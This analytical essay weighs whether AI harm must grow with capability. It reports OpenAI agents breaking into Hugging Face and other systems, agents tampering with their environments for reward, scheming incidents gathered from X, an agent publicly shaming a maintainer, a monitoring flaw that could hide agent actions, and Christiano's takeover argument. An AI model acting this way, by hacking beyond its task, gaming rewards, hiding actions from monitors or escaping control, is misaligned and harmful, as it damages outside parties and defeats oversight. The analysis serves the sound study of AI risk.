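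California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and made only 27 of those cases public. Some of the agents allegedly got into a foreign government's databases containing health information. Inc. Russia reports that the suit also names Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and that OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says every large developer faces the same risk. No court has tested the allegations yet. If the figures are right, roughly two-thirds of the cases were not made public, and any trend in the public cases would mostly reflect when OpenAI chose to disclose them.

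### A stronger tendency or a longer reach

OpenAI was already writing about reward hacking ten years ago, long before these break-ins. A model that can only write text may cheat by flattering whoever grades it, but once models can hack, they may cheat by breaking into a company. Harm can therefore grow even if models are no more inclined to cheat than before.

AISI looked for such behaviour in its own tests and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, or about one for every six runs. A single count can't establish a trend, so a comparison of two models is more useful. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra after turning off OpenAI's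 filters against hacking.

Those percentages combine how often a model tries with how often it succeeds. The table gives two invented explanations that fit them equally well.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a completed attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| If only skill grew | tries in 35%, succeeds in 18% of those | tries in 35%, succeeds in 83% of those |
| If only the tendency grew | tries in 7%, succeeds in 90% of those | tries in 32%, succeeds in 90% of those |

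Astra succeeded at Irregular's hacking challenges 2 to 4.5 times as often as Sol, depending on the level, so greater skill could explain from about half to nearly all of the 4.6-fold increase. AISI could show how much it explains by publishing how often each model started an attack, including failed attacks.

OpenAI found stronger evidence that the tendency can grow when it reviewed one of the training runs behind the unreleased research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. As training went on, agents tampered more often with parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to touch, because they sometimes earned a reward for it. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that other agents weren't meant to have, increased sharply. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate. It was about the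 same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. That share is harder to interpret because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many agents of each kind it launched.

Developers can also weaken the tendency. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym were more than 100 times rarer when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Growth in use could cancel a 100-fold reduction after about 6.6 doublings. That would take a little over two years if use doubled every four months, as business requests per user to OpenAI's large reasoning models recently did.

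### Reports from ordinary users

Test results can't establish how often agents misbehave in everyday work. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for cases of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what a system's developers or users want. They used language models to search 3.4 million posts with screenshots of AI conversations, or links to them, for clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

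Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts reporting possible scheming rose 1.7-fold. Growing interest in the subject therefore doesn't explain the whole rise. At that pace, incidents would double every seven or eight weeks, faster than any measure of capability discussed so far. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare incidents with the number of posts, not with the number of people running agents. If about five times as many people used agents in the last month as in the first, the rate per user wouldn't have changed.

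Most of the incidents were also fairly minor or only partly documented. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 out of 9, the lowest score that qualified, and none scored 9. The total includes agents that openly ignored an instruction, which isn't scheming because they concealed nothing. The highest-scoring case, with 8, began when a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an agent's code. The agent published a blog post shaming him, although its owner hadn't instructed it to do anything like that.

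When an agent does damage, such as deleting someone's files, it can be hard to tell whether it deliberately worked around a rule to finish its job or misunderstood a command. The difference matters for forecasting because more capable models should misunderstand fewer commands, just as they invent fewer court cases, but they may get better at working around rules. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed their classifier to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, so their count may leave out some deliberate damage.

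### Pauses and outside checks

OpenAI shut down ExploitGym on 20 July. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, though smaller runs continued. OpenAI said it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In August OpenAI moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to a single source in a Reuters report that Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* summarises. Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

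OpenAI paused training again after an agent used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet on 20 September. California says this pause lasted only five days, while The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it lasted 11. The two figures are compatible because training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, but OpenAI didn't announce the pause until 25 September, which left five full days before the restart. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming training. Training runs no longer have internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

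OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Outside evaluators have gained more access, but it is still limited. In October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. In November OpenAI announced access for Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will look for signs that models sabotage their developers' work, but only in models and training periods agreed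 in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material. METR's August investigation was narrower still and didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to address both.

### How much the harm slowed capability

The pauses are a rare case in which harm from AI directly slowed its development, but the delay was small. If all progress at OpenAI had stopped for 50 days, from 20 July to 28 August and for another 11 days in the autumn, its capability would have ended up about 25% lower than without the pauses, assuming capability doubles every four months. The real loss was probably smaller, since much of the work continued.

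A single pause delays growth without changing its doubling time. Repeated pauses do change it. If a company spends a share f of its time paused, a doubling time of d becomes

d / (1 − f)

OpenAI's pauses took up 50 of the 136 days from 20 July to 3 December, or 37%. If OpenAI kept pausing that much, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to a little over six months. Tests haven't shown a slowdown that large so far. GPT-6 Astra's score on the Epoch index was in line with the recent trend, and METR found in November that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. However, these results partly reflect training that OpenAI finished before the pauses, so a slowdown could still appear in 2027 models.

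Permanent security measures may delay research more than the pauses did. OpenAI says its new standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, which would reduce both. A pause at one company also leaves its competitors free to continue. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

Pausing works only after someone notices the harm. OpenAI kept testing after the warnings of May and June, and it paused training only after agents had broken into another company that could investigate and publish what it found. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. That is a guess, but METR's report gives one reason to take it seriously. Agents that falsified their records well enough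 might leave nothing for investigators to find. Pausing has also been voluntary so far, though California is asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, which would make at least some precautions compulsory.

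## Arguments over whether harm must rise with capability

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 limited one kind of harm by holding back capability. If that were the only way to limit harm, harm would have to rise whenever capability did. Whether anything else can limit harm depends partly on how fast safeguards improve and partly on how much capability contributes to each harm.

### Safeguards that lag behind

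A simple argument for rising harm is that more capable models can do more damage if nothing stops them, and defenses improve more slowly than the models do, so the damage that defenses fail to prevent will grow each year.

Yoshua Bengio made the claim about safeguards in February 2026, at the launch of that year's International AI Safety Report, to which 100 experts contributed. He told Transformer that the pace of advances was "still much greater" than progress in managing the risks. The report notes that companies have made more safety commitments, but also that models are getting harder to test before release because they increasingly detect when they are being tested. O'Neill and colleagues argue that safeguards lag because competition rewards profit and speed at the expense of safety. They add that harms can worsen one another, since AI misinformation weakens the institutions that oversee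 AI.

Rising harm doesn't follow from slow safeguards alone, though. Let capability double every d months, and let the damage it could do unchecked grow in proportion to capability raised to a positive power k. The potential damage then doubles every d/k months. If safeguards let through a share of it, and that share halves every m months, harm rises only when

d/k < m

Suppose capability doubles every four months (d = 4) and the effectiveness of safeguards doubles every seven (m = 7). If potential damage grows in proportion to capability (k = 1), harm doubles about every nine months. If potential damage grows only with the square root of capability (k = 0.5), it doubles every eight months, which is slower than safeguards improve, so harm slowly falls.

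Evidence on particular harms suggests that k varies widely. It is close to zero for sexual deepfakes, because the apps of 2023 were already good enough to make them, and probably much higher for hacking. Better models produce fewer invented citations. There is no common unit for comparing progress in risk management with progress in capability, so Bengio's statement is an informed judgment rather than a measurement. Some safeguards improve quickly, such as GPT-6 Astra's refusals of forbidden hacking requests, but refusals don't help with open-weight models or with agents that do damage nobody asked for.

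### "5,000 times more capable"

O'Neill and colleagues project that AI will be 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. They measure capability by the 80% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person if a model can complete it 80% of the time. GPT-4's was probably about one minute (a fifth of its 50% horizon), so they are forecasting a model that can usually finish a software job that takes a person 83 hours, or about two working weeks. The factor of 5,000 refers to the length of these tasks, though it is natural to imagine harm growing by a similar factor.

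That model would be very useful, and dangerous in the wrong hands, but it would be odd to call it "5,000 times more capable". Few people would say that a programmer who can do a two-week job is 5,000 times more capable than one who can do only a one-minute job.

O'Neill and colleagues use two measures of capability that produce very different results. Using task length, they project AI 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 25 times as capable as GPT-4. They also cite a framework that scores models across ten cognitive domains, on which GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%, making GPT-5 about twice as capable. A score capped at 100% can't grow 25-fold from 27%, but task length isn't necessarily the true measure of capability either.

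Neither factor carries over to harm, because being able to do longer tasks matters far more for hacking than for faking a photograph.

### Christiano's forecast of a takeover

Paul Christiano helped invent the human-feedback training behind ChatGPT and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three lectures in November 2026, speaking only for himself, he made a much stronger case that risk is outrunning the means of managing it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

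1. Training rewards models for high scores, and models increasingly cheat and lie to get them.
2. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and no available fix is dependable.
3. AI will soon speed up AI research, as it has already sped up mathematics, and this could produce systems better than people at almost everything.
4. Developers' security and governance aren't good enough to notice trouble in time and respond.

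Christiano concludes from this that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thinks the chance would be something like 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He says he has no quantitative model or set of similar past events from which to derive a number.

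The break-in at Hugging Face is good evidence for the claim about cheating. The introduction to the lectures says the attack unfolded almost like a takeover attempt, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over. Those are large exceptions. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano told reporters in October that such events had caused "very small-scale harms", and that more powerful systems trained on a broader range of tasks might cause irreversible ones. Researchers can only guess whether broader training would give agents the ambition to take over, because those systems don't exist yet.

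The comparison with mathematics is also weaker than it sounds, because a computer can check a formal proof automatically, whereas testing an idea for training a better model takes computing power. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and faces more of these bottlenecks, but points out that it also attracts far more money and attention. METR's findings at Anthropic give the comparison some support, although the models there mostly assist researchers.

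The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to putting numbers on such events at all. In the title of a 2024 essay, listed in *At a glance* among their main essays, they call these probabilities "too unreliable to inform policy". Christiano partly agrees, since he calls any such number a subjective opinion. But some decisions don't depend on the number. Better security at the laboratories would be worthwhile whether the risk were 5% or 50%, while a halt to all frontier training would be much harder to justify at 5%.

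*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article whose two writers disclaim any expertise in AI, objects that there is little sign of agents acting of their own volition. Christiano's argument can survive that objection because it requires only that systems pursue high scores by harmful means, and the article accepts that the agents broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating.

Even on this argument, harm isn't inevitable. Christiano's coin flip applies to the fastest path, and he thinks developers should probably slow down until their security and risk management are ready. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he worries that slowing down could also fail, because someone might steal a powerful system while its developer was holding it back (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

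### Slow adoption and fast attackers

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reach a much calmer conclusion by starting from how technologies spread. They separate progress in AI methods from the building of applications and from adoption. They argue that large effects on society come with adoption, that organisations adopt slowly, and that people can keep control of AI as they adopt it. They conclude that transformative effects will take decades, regardless of benchmark results. Their category of "normal" technology includes ones as important as electricity and the internet.

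At software companies, agents wrote much more code, but the companies finished planned features at about the same rate. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* expects armies and governments to have similar trouble turning AI's capabilities into results, so having the best model would have little effect on outcomes by itself.

However, the argument doesn't cover misuse, as its proponents acknowledge. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal doesn't need a training department or a regulator's approval. The amount of harm then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

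They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) whether AI is normal. In their account, Thompson accepts that AI's effect on jobs has been slow, but thinks dangers can emerge that even its developers didn't expect. He thinks this justifies extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

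Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such restrictions would be burdensome and wouldn't last. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, even though they could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can match a leading model within months. To contain dangerous capabilities, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then public access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually where researchers may work. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend investing in resilience instead, for example by helping hospitals, schools and power grids find their own security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would also help against attacks that don't involve AI.

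Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people can govern AI's harms as adoption proceeds is weakest where it relies on governments to coordinate, which they have mostly failed to do. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience needs many public bodies to act together, that the US federal government isn't known for this, and that its record so far has been underwhelming. Restricting a handful of companies may well be a worse policy in principle, but it requires less of the state.

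The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is another problem for this argument. The research model that led the attack had never been released to customers, so slow adoption offered no protection. A defender of the argument could reply that running thousands of agents with weak safeguards was a deployment choice, and that OpenAI could have chosen differently. That is true, but it counts any use as deployment, including tests inside a laboratory, and such use doesn't spread slowly.

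In October, Narayanan still held that AI is close enough to past technological revolutions for people to have a road map, according to the description of The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that AI can't be treated as a normal technology if it advances as much as he thinks it will. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how capable AI will become, and both sides could accept the same account of what has happened so far.

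### When a few months are enough

If attackers don't have to wait, the harm depends on how quickly defenders can respond. The argument for optimism is that any model that can find a security flaw can find it for defenders too, and that companies can give defenders the best models first. Defenders can then fix the flaws a new model finds before attackers have an unrestricted equivalent.

Software security offers a precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that programs for automatically finding software flaws have outperformed unaided human experts for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. But defences took time to catch up, and early in the internet's history 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

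For AI, the balance between attack and defence is less clear. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, cite a study in which the share of single attempts where the best models wrote a working attack on a real flaw rose from below 10% to almost 30% within 2025. They judged the net effect unclear because defence was also improving. A newsletter post from spring 2026, *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, describes the worry that although defence usually wins, attackers are getting many more attempts.

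The time that defenders have is

W = L + a − s

The time defenders have to prepare depends on how long an open-weight model takes to match a new closed one, how long attackers then need to put the open model to use, and when the defenders start work. Epoch AI estimated the lag between closed and open models at about four months in May 2026, and AISI found four to seven months for hacking. If the lag is four months and attackers need one more, a security company that gets access to the closed model a month before release has six months to prepare. A hospital that starts three months after release has two.

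Whether W is long enough depends on how fast fixes spread. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems are fixed in each period of length h, the share still vulnerable after W is 2^(−W/h). The three values of h below are invented.

| Time for half of the remaining systems to get a fix | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, as for software that updates itself | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
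| Two months, as for a company's servers | 25% | 9% |
| One year, as for old hospital equipment | 79% | 67% |

Three more months matter most in practice for the middle row, because software that updates itself is nearly safe and old equipment is mostly exposed with or without the extra time. Unfixed flaws also pile up when repairs are slow. If a new model exposes the same number of flaws every three months and half of the unfixed flaws are repaired each year, the backlog levels off at more than five models' worth.

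A few unfixed flaws can still matter. If three-quarters of systems have a fix, a thief who attacks at random will do about a quarter as much damage, but a state that wants to get into one particular ministry needs only one overlooked flaw.

The window can also close early. L falls to zero if someone steals or leaks the closed model, which is one of Christiano's fears, or if details of the flaw itself leak. According to thezvi's *AI #191*, a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, became public in October 2026, a day before its fix was due. Whether a person or an AI found it, attackers could learn of the flaw before defenders had the fix. Thezvi expected many rarely maintained sites never to recover.

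Biology differs from software because nobody can update the human body overnight. But some of the best defences don't depend on what the next model reveals. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can already screen their orders, and governments can already track dangerous materials. For these measures, whether anyone uses them matters more than how many months defences lag behind.

### A century of American road deaths

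People sometimes cite cars as proof that a technology can spread without its harm growing at the same rate. They argue that driving once killed far more people per mile, that society reduced the harm even as car use grew enormously, and that AI can follow the same path. Official US figures support the claims about cars, but the details are less reassuring.

| Year | Miles driven | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
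|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 55 billion | about 13,300 | 24.1 |
| 1972 | 1,260 billion | about 54,600 | 4.3 |
| 2023 | about 3,250 billion | about 40,900 | 1.26 |

Over the whole period, miles driven rose about 59-fold and the death rate per mile fell 19-fold, so total deaths roughly tripled. Deaths grew much more slowly than driving, but they kept rising for the first half-century and had quadrupled by 1972.

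Road deaths fell after 1972 because growth in driving slowed more than improvement in safety did. Between 1921 and 1972, deaths per mile driven halved about every 21 years, while miles driven doubled every 11. Between 1972 and 2023, the death rate took about 29 years to halve and miles driven took 37 years to double. Progress was also uneven, with the rate rising from 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021.

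AI use is growing much faster than driving ever did. Among OpenAI's business customers, requests per active user have recently been doubling about every 15 months. To keep total harm from rising, harm per request would have to halve at least that often. That is about 17 times as fast as the American road death rate fell in its better half-century. But a developer can update a model for all its users overnight, whereas an unsafe car may stay on the road for 15 years.

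The road death rate fell for many reasons, including seat belts, airbags, better roads, drink-driving laws and emergency medicine. Several conditions made these measures possible or effective, and AI meets some of those conditions better than others.

Researchers could find out which road safety measures worked because police and hospitals record deaths, but AI's harms often go unrecorded. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds important limits in the European duty to report serious incidents. It mentions two incidents from May and June 2026, at RubyGems and an Australian government health portal, that came to light only later. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting adverse events after a model's release. They add that existing regulators may have the powers to act on such reports, so better counting needn't wait for new AI laws.

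Someone is also responsible for each car. Drivers need licences, vehicles carry number plates, and since the 1960s federal law has set safety standards for new cars and required manufacturers to recall defective ones. Companies can similarly withdraw a closed AI model, but not an open-weight one.

A seat belt that protected people in 1980 still protects them, because car crashes don't adapt to safety measures. Hackers and fraudsters do adapt, so a filter that stops most attacks this year may stop few next year. Accidental errors are much more like crashes, since no one is trying to get around a tool that checks whether every cited case exists. This is one reason to expect false citations to follow the pattern of road safety sooner than fraud does.

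Finally, a single crash kills only a few people, so the death toll changes gradually, and a country can learn from thousands of crashes before it settles on a law. A technology that could cause one enormous disaster doesn't allow that kind of learning. The comparison with roads is therefore most useful for frequent, limited, accidental harms, and is of little use for an engineered pandemic or a takeover.

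### Forecasts of further progress

Harms that depend on better models would also stop growing if capability did. Statisticians can fit either an S-curve or an exponential to the record, and supplies of chips and power will limit growth at some point. BetaKit quotes Christiano as saying that the current pace can't last indefinitely, but that there is "really no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years. He thinks another ten years of progress is reasonably likely.

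In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs, which suggested that developers hadn't run out of better techniques. They thought further improvement was more likely than a plateau, and the results of 2026 have so far proved them right.

Forecasters give dates that differ by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027. That date looks early, because in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed at or needed human help with more than half of real research tasks lasting two to four hours. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that METR's horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which is between METR's own estimates.

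The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on earlier questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence, under which a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected the system in 2050, and superforecasters expected it in 2047. The experts' two answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050.

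The institute's forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress before. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. Models from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

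Other forecasts have moved in the same direction. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median forecast date for a first general AI system on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026. In an earlier interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel gave Christiano's estimates for very advanced AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Patel now summarises Christiano's view as a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a system powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. The two questions aren't identical, but the change is far too large to be explained by wording.

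Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI progress should probably predict earlier dates, though how much earlier is hard to say. Their clearest misses concern mathematics and benchmarks, where answers are easy to check. The institute's definition also covers work that is hard to assess, such as managing people or arguing a case in court. Forecasters could be badly wrong about easily checked tasks and still be roughly right about when AI will be able to do everything.
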